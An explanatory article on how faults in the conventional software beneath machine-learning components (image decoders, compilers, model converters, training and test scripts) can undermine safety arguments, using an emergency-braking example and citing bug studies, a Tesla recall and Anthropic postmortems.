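# How good the software beneath a machine-learning component must be for a safety argument

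## What is the software beneath a machine-learning component, and what is a safety argument?

A machine-learning component is a part of a product that does its work with a model fitted to data rather than with rules written by a programmer. Carmakers use these components to find pedestrians in camera images, and developers in aviation and medicine want them for taxiing aircraft or reading retinal scans. The model itself is little more than a long list of numbers, called weights, and a description of the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Other software must supply the input and carry out the arithmetic on a chip. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, therefore define the component as the model deployed on a computing platform, which includes both hardware and software.

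Supporting software is all the conventional software that a machine-learning component depends on, whether it runs in the finished product or only helped to make the model. Most developers work with a framework, a library for building, training and running models, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Tran and Dang note in *Numbat* (2026) that a mainstream installation for graphics processors takes up gigabytes across hundreds of packages, and they wrote their own framework partly to avoid this bulk. Engineers who argue that a car is safe because its model did well in tests are also relying on much of this supporting software, usually without mentioning it.

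### One image, from the camera to the brakes

The example here is a car that brakes by itself when a pedestrian is in its way. Its design follows SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK and presents a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. SMIRK brakes only for simulated pedestrians, and its developers warn against putting it in a real vehicle. A production car would add the device drivers, operating system and on-board chip described below.

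A radar tracks objects ahead, and a small routine works out the time to collision. If that time falls below 4 seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network called YOLOv5 that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. At 70 km/h, the top speed SMIRK allows, the car travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds. The camera delivers ten images a second, so at that speed the car moves nearly 2 metres between images.

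The image begins as electrical readings on the sensor. The camera driver, a program that operates the device on behalf of the operating system, copies them into memory. If the camera sends compressed images, a decoder rebuilds the pixels. Further routines scale the image to the network's input size, put the colour channels in the right order and convert brightness values to the numerical range the developers used in training.

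Libraries differ in how they carry out these steps, and the differences can reduce a model's accuracy. *SysNoise* (2023) decoded the same image file with three common libraries and got different pixel values, in part because some libraries use a faster approximation of one decoding step. A model trained with one decoder lost accuracy when it was run with another. *ML-EXray* (2021) left the model unchanged and introduced one mistake at a time in the steps before it: a different resizing method, swapped colour channels, the wrong numerical scale, or a rotated picture. Both image classifiers and object detectors lost accuracy.

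The next piece is the inference runtime, the software that runs a trained model in the product. It reads the model file and works through the network layer by layer. For the heavy arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, it calls numerical libraries, which send the work to the graphics processor through its driver. The operating system divides memory and processor time among these programs and anything else running on the computer. If it starts the detector late, the car will have travelled another few metres by the time a correct answer arrives.

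The network's raw output is many overlapping candidate boxes. Post-processing code discards those with low confidence, merges duplicates and converts the coordinates back to those of the original image. A wrong threshold can delete a pedestrian that the network had found. SMIRK then runs one check that compares the image with the training data and rejects anything too unfamiliar, and another that applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not float above the ground. If the detection passes both checks, the brake manager sends its request to the brakes.

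### The model, from the car back to the data

Engineers usually convert a trained network before it runs in a car. They export the trained model, the version that exists in the framework, to an exchange format that other tools can read, and a compiler then turns it into instructions for the car's chip. The result is the deployed model. Tran and Dang point out that this route to small or embedded devices uses tools separate from the software that trained the model.

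Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that under the aviation software standard DO-178C, a verification result for source code does not count for the executable program unless the developers also certify the compilation. The same reasoning applies to a neural network, because a converter and a compiler transform the model that engineers tested into the one that brakes the car.

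Earlier in the process, test scripts run the trained model on images that its developers held back, compare its boxes with the correct ones and compute the error rates. Before that, the framework trains the model by repeatedly calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusting the weights accordingly. A mistake in this code seldom stops the run. In Tran and Dang's experience, a defective run usually converges to a slightly worse model without showing any sign of the defect on the screen.

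The data pipeline is the code that collects, cleans, transforms and delivers data. For SMIRK, scripts ran 4,928 simulator scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with other objects, producing about 185 gigabytes of images and annotations. Another script turned the simulator's pixel-by-pixel record of where each pedestrian stood into bounding boxes, which served as the labels, the correct answers for training. In projects with real footage, people draw the boxes and software stores and converts them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, says that a learned component has a set of training examples where a conventional component has a written specification. An error in a labelling script, such as placing every box ten pixels too low, therefore changes what the component is specified to do.

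In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, considers development and operational software separately because the two are likely to differ. In the emergency brake, the camera driver, decoder, runtime, numerical libraries, graphics driver, operating system and post-processing code run in the car. The data pipeline, training framework, test scripts, converter and compiler run only at the developer's premises.

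The line between software that runs in the car and software that stays in the office is blurred. A compiler stays in the office but its output runs in the car, whereas a test script produces only a figure in a document. The Club follows aviation practice in separating tools that can put an error into the product from tools that can only fail to detect one, and it counts the code that prepares training data among the first kind. Image decoding happens both in the office and in the car, often in two different programs. While building their framework, Tran and Dang found a silent fault, meaning a bug that causes no crash or error message, in their own image decoder. It shifted every decoded pixel, by 9 to 20 intensity levels on average.

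### Claims, arguments and evidence

In many industries, developers write a safety case to show that a product is safe. Hawkins and colleagues adopt a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the detector misses few pedestrians". Evidence is whatever supports the claim. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) lists safety analyses and software inspections, among other kinds. The safety argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. People tend to leave it out, but a test report with a miss rate of 7% does not by itself show that 7% is low enough, or that the figure will hold on the road.

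For the emergency brake, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still step in. Or it may brake hard for nothing, which they call ghost braking, and which leaves the driver almost no chance to react. The top claim has to cover both. A fragment of the case, simplified to three levels, could look like this:

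- On the roads and in the weather that its makers specified, the car makes an emergency stop if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and only then.
  - The trained model recognises pedestrians well enough.
    - On images held back from training, it missed no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. *Evidence: the test report.*
    - The software that prepared the data, trained the model and scored the test is adequate.
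  - The deployed model does in the car what the trained model did in the test.
    - The two models gave matching results on the same images. *Evidence: a log of the comparison.*
    - The software that runs the model in the car is adequate.

The 7% limit is a SMIRK requirement; the rest is an illustration. The reasoning that joins the levels is that if the model is good enough in the test and behaves the same way in the car, it will be good enough in the car, provided that the test images resemble what the camera will capture. A full case would have more branches, including one for a monitor, a separate element that detects wrong or implausible output and triggers a safe response.

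The claim "The supporting software is adequate" appears twice, low in the argument, with no evidence beside it. The neighbouring claims also depend on it. The test report is evidence about the model only if the scripts that produced it counted correctly, and the comparison log is weak evidence if both models read their images through the same faulty decoder.

AMLAS has no single place for the claim either. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to justify their choice of tools in a log of the model's development. For test results, they also require a claim that the test platform is representative enough of the product's platform, but they do not develop this claim. After integrating the component into the system, engineers must show that it still meets its safety requirements. All of this depends on adequate software, but the pattern includes no statement of how good that software has to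 be.

### Inaccurate models and faulty software

A machine-learning detector can miss a pedestrian even when all the software around it works as intended. The person may be half hidden behind a parked van or look unlike anyone in the training images. The National Academies' committee treats such errors as inherent to machine-learning components, which have significant error rates because sensing is incomplete and the method is statistical. This inaccuracy is different from a software fault, which occurs when software does something other than what its design calls for.

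In October 2021, a Tesla firmware update broke the communication between two chips in the car's computer when the car woke from certain standby modes, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021). The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently than they should, and the system computed negative speeds for other vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The report does not identify the networks themselves as the cause, and Tesla restored the link between the chips with a new firmware release.

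Safety standards for cars separate hazards by cause, even when the effect, such as ghost braking, feels the same to the driver. Borg and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as intended but the intended function is not good enough.

An inaccurate model and faulty software also need different remedies. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of compensating for an inaccurate model by taking a majority vote over several consecutive images. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, independently from one image to the next, it will miss that pedestrian in three or more images out of five only about 0.3% of the time. Real misses cluster, since a half-hidden person stays half hidden for a while, but the vote still helps. The vote does nothing against software that swaps the colour channels, because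 all five images are wrong in the same way.

This sort of fault is systematic, meaning that an error in design or coding causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Tesla's engineers could reproduce theirs at will within a day of the first complaints. A systematic fault need not be frequent, however. The Tesla fault occurred only after a particular sequence of events, and it must have looked like chance to an owner.

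Random faults are physical, such as a part wearing out or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. Engineers can't predict when one will occur, but they can measure how often such faults occur across many identical parts, and they can add a second computer that is unlikely to fail at the same moment. The second computer doesn't protect against a bug in the decoder if both run the same decoder. Software does not wear out, so its own faults are all systematic, but random hardware faults can still affect it. For example, a flipped bit may change one of the network's weights. The Safety-Critical Systems Club cites evidence that networks tolerate flipped bits better when each weight is stored as an index into a short table of values rather than as an ordinary floating-point number.

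Systematic faults have no measured failure rate, unlike parts that wear out, so safety standards grade the care that goes into development. This grade is called an integrity level, and it rises with the harm a failure could cause. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, ISO 26262 has automotive levels (ASIL) A to D, and aviation has design assurance levels (DAL) from E up to A.

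Most of the software beneath the pedestrian detector did not start out with a grade of this kind. The Club observes that machine-learning libraries and tool kits are generally not developed as rigorously as safety standards require, but both claims of adequacy in the fragment above depend on them. How good must this software be before an engineer may sign those claims? The answer could be an integrity level, a failure rate, a limit on how far the deployed model may differ from the trained one, or only an account of what somebody checked.

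## How can a fault in this software undermine the safety argument?

The safety case for the emergency brake uses a test in the office as evidence of how the brake will behave on the road. A software fault can undermine that argument in four ways. Faulty software in the car can give the brakes a wrong or late answer, or none at all. Faulty training code can produce a worse detector. Faulty data or test code can make the evidence about the detector wrong without changing the detector itself. The car can also run the detector differently from the test computer, in which case even a correct test report doesn't describe how the detector behaves in the car.

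### Wrong, late or missing output in the car

Suppose an engineer investigating why a car brakes for objects that aren't there raises the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 and forgets to change it back. The network then detects a half-hidden pedestrian with a score of 0.6, but the post-processing code discards the detection and no request reaches the brakes. Or suppose the operating system delays the detector for half a second while another program writes to disk. At 70 km/h the car travels almost 10 metres in that time, and the correct detection arrives too late.

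A monitor can catch a program crash by detecting that no result has arrived for a few tenths of a second. The deleted box is harder to catch, because an empty list of boxes is also the normal output on an empty road. The Safety-Critical Systems Club doubts that every failure of a learned component will be detectable from outside, and suggests a built-in test. In the car, the software could run a stored picture of a pedestrian through the detector every few seconds. This would expose the wrong threshold only if the pedestrian were hard enough to detect that its score fell below 0.8. The network's confidence score is not much help either, because it can be high when the network is wrong.

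### A worse detector from faulty training code

Developers often mirror some of the training images to add variety. If their script mirrors the picture but not the boxes that mark pedestrians, the boxes on those images will be on the wrong side. The detector still learns from the other images but misses, say, 12% of pedestrians. A sound test then shows a miss rate above SMIRK's 7% limit, and the developers don't release the detector, even if they never find the fault. The safety argument can therefore rely on the test without claiming that the training code was correct.

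The protection covers only situations that appear in the test images. If 10 of 5,000 test images show a wheelchair user, a training fault that makes the detector miss all of them adds 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. The system found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. In one case, the loading code swapped the rows and columns in some of the model's weight tables, which still passed every check of their dimensions because they were square. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell, as it does in a healthy run. In another case, the software stored weights in a 16-bit format too coarse for the small corrections that training makes. In a single step, 92%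 of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value, but the loss looked normal.

These runs were far larger than the training of a pedestrian detector, and the models were new to the frameworks, so the number of problems is weak evidence about cars. But developers of detectors also load existing weights and apply small corrections to them, and they watch the same kind of loss curve. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a similar bug in a popular library for training language models. The loss fell throughout, and the error was found only when a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

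### Wrong evidence from faulty data or test code

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 images, each with one pedestrian within 50 metres. It returns no boxes on 100 images and puts its box in the wrong place on another 40, so it misses 14% of the pedestrians. If the test script skips the images where the detector returned no boxes, because there is nothing to compare, it counts 40 misses in 900 images and reports a miss rate of 4.4%, which is well under the limit.

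No later step in the office will correct this number. The deployed model matches the trained one when the engineers compare them, because both miss the same pedestrians. The developers may also use the faulty score to choose between versions of the detector, and the script gives a better score to a version that returns nothing on difficult images.

*torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking models before training, lists real bugs of this kind. In one, the code computed accuracy on arrays whose shapes did not match. Common numerical libraries stretch some mismatched arrays to fit, so the script compares each prediction with every label instead of only its own. If 10% of the images contain a pedestrian and the detector reports a pedestrian in 10% of the images, the script will print 82% accuracy regardless of which images the detector got right.

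Established test libraries can also give different scores for the same output. In medical imaging, software outlines an organ or tumour, and developers score the overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1. Test scripts for detectors commonly use the same measure to decide whether a box counts as a hit. *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components* (2024) compared several libraries on the same images and found an overlap of 0.50 with TensorFlow and 0.003 with all the others. Another common score measures the distance between two outlines, and *MeshMetrics* (2025) reports that five open-source tools differed on it by more than 100 millimetres. Some of the differences came from ambiguous definitions and others from the way the tools trace a boundary.

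Typical cases may not reveal that two implementations of the same metric give different results. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) compared tools with a reference implementation on 80 pairs of outlines. Two tools differed from the reference by 0.02 millimetres on average, but by 1.29 millimetres on the worst pair.

Software faults can also undermine mathematical proofs about a network, because engineers use software to produce them. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a benchmark targeting rounding errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong. It also cites a 2025 competition in which the same verification gave different results on different hardware.

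### A car that runs the detector differently

The test report can be right about the trained model and still not apply to the car. *SysNoise* measured the effect by training networks with one fixed set of software choices and then changing the choices around the finished network. The table gives the results for an image classifier and an object detector, both built on the widely used ResNet-50 network. Before the changes, the classifier had an accuracy of 76.39%, and the detector scored 37.36 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

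| What differed from training | Classifier, points lost | Detector, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Image decoding | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing, average over methods | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing, worst method | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rounding sizes up instead of down in one type of layer | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Method of enlarging intermediate images | – | 1.66 |
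| Formula for box coordinates | – | 2.39 |
| All of these together | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The decoder affects the classifier but hardly affects the detector, so an engineer working on a pedestrian detector should worry more about resizing, rounding and the formula for the boxes. Two versions of that formula are common in hardware vendors' software, and they differ only in whether the code adds 1 when it calculates a box. Neither version is a bug on its own, so each would pass its own tests, and the fault arises only when training uses one version and the car uses the other.

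The combined loss is more than a quarter of the detector's score. This can happen when nobody matches these settings, but a careful team would match many of them. The figures also come from older networks, and a one-point drop in this score does not mean that the detector misses one percent more pedestrians.

The effect of lower numerical precision depends on the model. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers had almost no effect on the *SysNoise* classifiers. But *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic broke large vision models on small devices, and that keeping 32 bits in the affected part of the network prevented this.

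The same machine-learning model can give different results on different devices. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites experiments by Cidon and colleagues in which the classification of 14–17% of images varied between types of phone. Image compression and sensor signal processing contributed to this variation.

Some faults appear only under conditions that the test bench never creates. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) documents wrong matrix multiplications in 11 releases of PyTorch on Apple's graphics processors. The errors depend on the size of the matrices, their layout in memory and the library version, so a developer who tests only with small inputs will never see them.

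### Why wrong code can appear to work

Programmers usually find bugs by running the code and comparing the result with the one they expected, but nobody knows in advance what weights a training run should produce. The Safety-Critical Systems Club adds that bugs are hard to reproduce because many learning processes involve chance, and that "incorrect code can appear to be working" because developers judge success statistically.

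Some of the randomness in training is deliberate, because the software starts from random weights and shuffles the images. The rest comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a very different final model.

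Pham and colleagues measured the spread in 2020 and found, according to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), that deliberate randomness could change accuracy by up to 10.8%. The remaining variation, from the way the software carries out the arithmetic, changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class of objects by up to 52.4%. These are the largest differences they saw, not typical ones. But a safety claim is often about one class or subgroup, such as children at dusk, for which the result can change a lot while the overall score stays steady.

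A fault that lowers performance by one percentage point can easily go unnoticed amid this variation. If identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, engineers would need about 16 training runs with the faulty code and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to suspect that piece of code to know to make the comparison.

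The result of a sound test on a particular detector holds for the network that the developers tested, however much chance variation affected its training. But it doesn't carry over to a retrained network, even one trained from the same data and code.

Engineers can avoid much of the noise by checking training in smaller pieces. Wen and colleagues compared the corrections computed in a single training step, rather than the final models, with those from an independent implementation. The difference was at most 3.44 times the measured noise in steps without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times in steps that failed because of one. Of the 32 silent problems, 29 were first found when the system compared a separate part of training with a trusted reference. At least half of the 32 occurred in runs that had trained stably to the end.

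### One fault behind several pieces of evidence

Suppose the routine that scales images cuts off the rightmost strip of every picture, and the developers use it for training, testing and operation. Their labelling script discards boxes that fall outside the picture, so neither the training data nor the test data includes pedestrians in that strip. The trained and deployed models give the same output because both receive the same cropped picture. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images also accepts these pictures, because the training pictures were cropped in the same way. The system would therefore miss a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at the far right, and none of these checks would reveal the fault.

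Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or pieces of evidence that were assumed to be independent. An engineer might estimate that the test and the comparison of the two models would each overlook a serious fault one time in ten. If the checks were independent, both would overlook it only one time in a hundred. But the comparison can't catch a fault in the shared scaling routine that the test has missed, so the chance of overlooking such a fault remains one in ten.

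A fault shared by the training software and the car's software can also be harmless until somebody repairs it. If both swap red and blue, the network learns from swapped images and may work well. If a programmer later corrects the camera software in the car but does not retrain the network, the images it receives will no longer match those it learned from.

Running the same library on two kinds of processor may not reveal faults that affect both. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing CPUs with GPUs missed 30 of 31 silent bugs, presumably because both shared much of the faulty logic. Separate projects can also share faults. In research on identifying molecules, *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) found that teams had copied scripts and reused components without examining their settings, and that undocumented defaults had inflated the reported performance of later methods. A car developer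 who checks a detector against a competitor's should therefore ask whether both teams use the same decoder and test library.

To catch the missing strip, the developers need evidence that does not pass through the scaling routine. They could have people label the raw camera images, or put a dummy at the edge of a test track and see whether the car brakes.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

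In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic gives an unusually detailed account of faults in the software that runs its Claude language models. The postmortem covers August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had become worse.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

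On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to words or symbols that did not fit, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in a compiler. To choose the next word, the software ranks the candidates by probability. In December 2024, engineers discovered that the software sometimes dropped the most probable candidate, because the compiler had moved some of the calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers and the results no longer matched. They installed a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it also concealed a bug in a fast, approximate ranking routine. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this routine returned completely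 wrong results. Whether the error appeared depended on which operations ran before and after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact routine.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and had first tried its changes on small groups of users, but these checks did not reveal the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A majority vote over several images in a car could likewise hide occasional runtime errors until several occur close together. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

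Another bug reached users in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code, a programming assistant, was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and a period of use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated changes, one present only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic responded by having more of its employees use exactly the version that customers have.

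These answers were not safety-critical in the way a car's brakes are. But the model's weights did not cause the faults in either year, so a safety case based only on tests of the model would have looked just as strong during the faults as before them.

### Telling a software fault from a model error

Incident reports do not always make it possible to separate software faults from other causes. Anthropic reproduced the compiler bug but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change as a precaution. Some complaints about that model could have come from the compiler, the other bugs or ordinary model errors. In the 2026 case, two of the three causes were deliberate changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons and an instruction to be brief. These were poor decisions rather than software faults, because the software did what its designers intended.

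Tesla's recall report traces the false braking of October 2021 to a communication fault between two chips, but it does not state whether the neural networks or the code after them produced the negative speeds. Tesla counted 39 customer reports as related or possibly related to the fault, so some may have been ordinary false alarms.

If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, investigators can replay the event, provided that the car stored the raw camera image, the network's output and the software versions. The Safety-Critical Systems Club asks developers to record enough information to reconstruct what the algorithm did. The investigators can then run the image through an independent implementation of the network. If this version detects the pedestrian, the fault is probably in the car's software. If it also misses the pedestrian, the cause could be a model error or a bug in the training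 code or the labelling script. To find out which, they would have to examine the training code and the data, which the car does not record.

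## How good is this software today?

Carmakers seldom publish the code in their products, so researchers study open-source frameworks, compilers and converters, and the code that academic teams release with their detectors. They usually start from an issue tracker, the public list where users report problems and developers reply. They take a sample of reports, throw out misunderstandings and duplicates, and sort the rest by symptom and cause. This shows which kinds of fault occur, but it can't give a failure rate, because nobody records how often the software ran correctly.

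### Frameworks and their compilers

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of silent faults in Keras, the part of TensorFlow that its users mostly program with. Three reviewers read each of 1,168 closed bug reports and kept the 77 bugs that were silent and reproducible and that the developers had acknowledged and fixed.

Some of the 77 bugs were trivial, such as a progress bar that printed hundreds of thousands of equals signs, but others were serious. One user trained a toy model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it again and got 50%. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, but when another user set it to zero, the weights kept moving. The reviewers rated each bug by its effect, from a cosmetic flaw up to a change in the model's results. At least 19 bugs received the top rating, 13 of them errors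 in calculation and 6 in saving or loading.

The bugs in saving and loading matter for the emergency brake because every trained model is saved to a file and then loaded in the car. If the developers test the model in memory before saving it, the test report may describe a different model from the one in the car.

Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers, who generally agreed that silent bugs have a significant impact. Those answers are opinions, though, and the bugs in the study are years old and have been fixed. PyTorch also now matters more than TensorFlow. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023), 89% of the 92 engineers surveyed used PyTorch and 37% used TensorFlow.

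PyTorch 2 has a compiler that rewrites a model's program to make it run faster. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, examined the 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. The compiler accounted for 138 of them, more than any other component. In 57 of the 138, the compiled model gave wrong output without warning. These silent faults were almost as common as crashes.

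Li and colleagues searched two years of reports that mention the compiler, 2,542 in all, and found 116 confirmed silent bugs with a known cause. In 44, the compiler mistranslated a mathematical operation, often one with unusual settings or extreme input values. Another 39 involved memory. Programs often save space by overwriting a table of numbers instead of making a new one. If another variable refers to the same table, its values change too, but a compiler that doesn't account for the sharing keeps using the old values. In 23 cases the compiler misread the user's program or reused an earlier reading that no longer applied. Most of the rest came from settings, numerical precision or outside libraries. In one, PyTorch passed another compiler an option called "unsafe math optimizations", and this changed the rounding.

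In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied only the part of the PyTorch compiler that reads the user's program. They found 123 bugs that users had reported and developers had fixed. Of these, 88 caused crashes, 7 caused timeouts, and the other 28 gave wrong results. In one of those 28, the compiled program ignored a programmer's definition of when two objects are equal, so a test for "not equal" gave the wrong answer.

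### Model converters and the developers' own code

Jajal and colleagues sampled 200 closed reports about converters to the ONNX exchange format, half from PyTorch and half from TensorFlow. A third concerned models that behaved differently after conversion. About three quarters of the defects arose in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent. Converters failed more often on unusual models, so a team with a standard network such as YOLOv5 probably faces a lower risk than these reports suggest.

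In the survey, 32 of 54 engineers said they commonly had problems with ONNX. Of these, 19 mentioned crashes and 19 mentioned differences in performance between the original and the converted model. Only 5 of the 16 engineers who described their remedies said they test the converted model by running it. However, only 4% of the people invited took part, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

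Direct trials of converters have given mixed results. According to *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), Openja and colleagues found in 2022 that conversion to ONNX and to Apple's Core ML format preserved accuracy, though they tried only five models. Jajal and colleagues cite a study by Louloudakis and colleagues that found failures in 10 of 36 conversions between frameworks.

After conversion, the model goes to a compiler or an inference runtime. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes a tool that looks for bugs in the compiler TVM and in ONNX Runtime, a widely used inference runtime. Developers confirmed 42 of the bugs it found, 36 of which were crashes.

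The share of wrong results varies widely between the studies:

| Study | Software | What the researchers counted | Wrong results or other silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | Keras | 1,168 closed bug reports | 77 (7%) |
| Li and colleagues | PyTorch compiler | 138 high-priority reports | 57 (41%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | PyTorch compiler, front end | 123 fixed bugs | 28 (23%) |
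| Jajal and colleagues | Converters to ONNX | 200 closed reports | about 66 (33%) |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation* | TVM and ONNX Runtime | 42 confirmed finds | 6 (14%) |

Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose their samples. Tambon and colleagues started from everything labelled "bug", including reports that turned out to be users' mistakes. Li and colleagues took only reports that PyTorch's developers considered urgent, and developers may well treat a wrong answer as more urgent than a crash. The table therefore doesn't show that PyTorch's compiler is six times worse than Keras.

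Developers' own scripts add more faults to those in the libraries. *torchtest2* reviewed two published collections of real bugs, which together contained 27 silent ones. A tool that checks only the model, before training, could have caught 6 of them. The other 21 were mostly in the training loop, the data pipeline, the framework or the software that spreads training over several processors. What Wen and colleagues found at Amazon fits this pattern.

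### Software for vehicles

Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that carmakers and suppliers use extensively. In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, Tabani and colleagues (2019) measured how closely Apollo's code followed ISO 26262's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. They point out that driving software is larger and more complex than other software in a car, and that much of it was written for the mainstream market.

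*From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) reports that an assessment of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, against ISO 26262 found significant gaps, especially in modules that use deep-learning libraries on graphics processors. Some of these gaps are hard to close. For example, ISO 26262 discourages programs from requesting memory while they run and from using pointers freely, but code for graphics processors ordinarily does both. The guidelines exclude habits that often lead to bugs, but a departure from them isn't itself a bug, so the assessment shows only that Apollo lacked one kind of evidence of careful work. The assessment is also seven years old, and Baidu has released many versions of Apollo since.

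Camara and colleagues examined 178 repositories of published research code from two leaderboards on which research teams compare systems that locate cars, pedestrians and cyclists in three dimensions. The leaderboards listed 719 models, but 421 had no link to code. The median repository had 14,000 lines of code.

Camara and colleagues used static analysis, which checks code without running it. Pylint flags mistakes such as an undefined variable or a function call with the wrong number of arguments, and Bandit looks for patterns that an attacker could exploit. They called a repository production-ready if Pylint found no critical error, meaning one that would stop the program, and Bandit found no high-severity security issue. Thirteen repositories, or 7.3%, passed.

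This figure makes the code look worse than it probably is. Each of these models has a score on a leaderboard, so its code must have run at least once on its makers' computers. Many of the critical errors must therefore be false alarms or lie in parts of the code that the makers didn't use. For instance, Pylint reports an error if a library the code needs is missing from the computer running the analysis. One false alarm is enough to fail a repository, and large repositories have more chances to fail. The error counts also contain a mistake. The paper gives a total of 1,612 errors and a mean of 55.7 per repository, but 178 repositories with that mean would have about 9,900 errors.

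The most common security issue was unsafe loading of PyTorch models, which Bandit found in 144 repositories, or 80.9%. PyTorch traditionally stores models in a format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs the instructions when it opens the file. An attacker who tampers with a model file could lower the detector's sensitivity without anyone noticing. Bandit rates this issue as medium, so it did not affect the 7.3%. The danger also depends on the PyTorch version. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default accepts only plain data from such files, so the same line of code can be risky with an old version and largely harmless with a new one.

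Bandit rates problems by their security risk, and their order of importance for a safety argument can be quite different. In 69 repositories, Bandit found code that catches an error and then does nothing about it. It rates this pattern as low severity because an attacker gains little from it, and a repository full of such code can still count as production-ready. In the emergency brake, such code could hide a failure to read a camera image, and the detector would keep using the previous image while the pedestrian walked into the road.

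Static analysis also has no correct results to compare the program's output with. A script that mirrors a picture but not its pedestrian boxes is valid Python, and so is a box formula that adds 1 when the training code did not. Pylint and Bandit would pass both. A clean report from tools like these supports the claim that programmers avoided certain known mistakes, but it is very weak evidence that the detector will put its boxes in the right place.

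### How testers find silent faults

To find wrong results, testers have to run the software and recognise when a result is wrong. Crashes are easy to recognise, but *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no general rule exists for silent faults, because the correct output depends on the function, the input and the context of the call.

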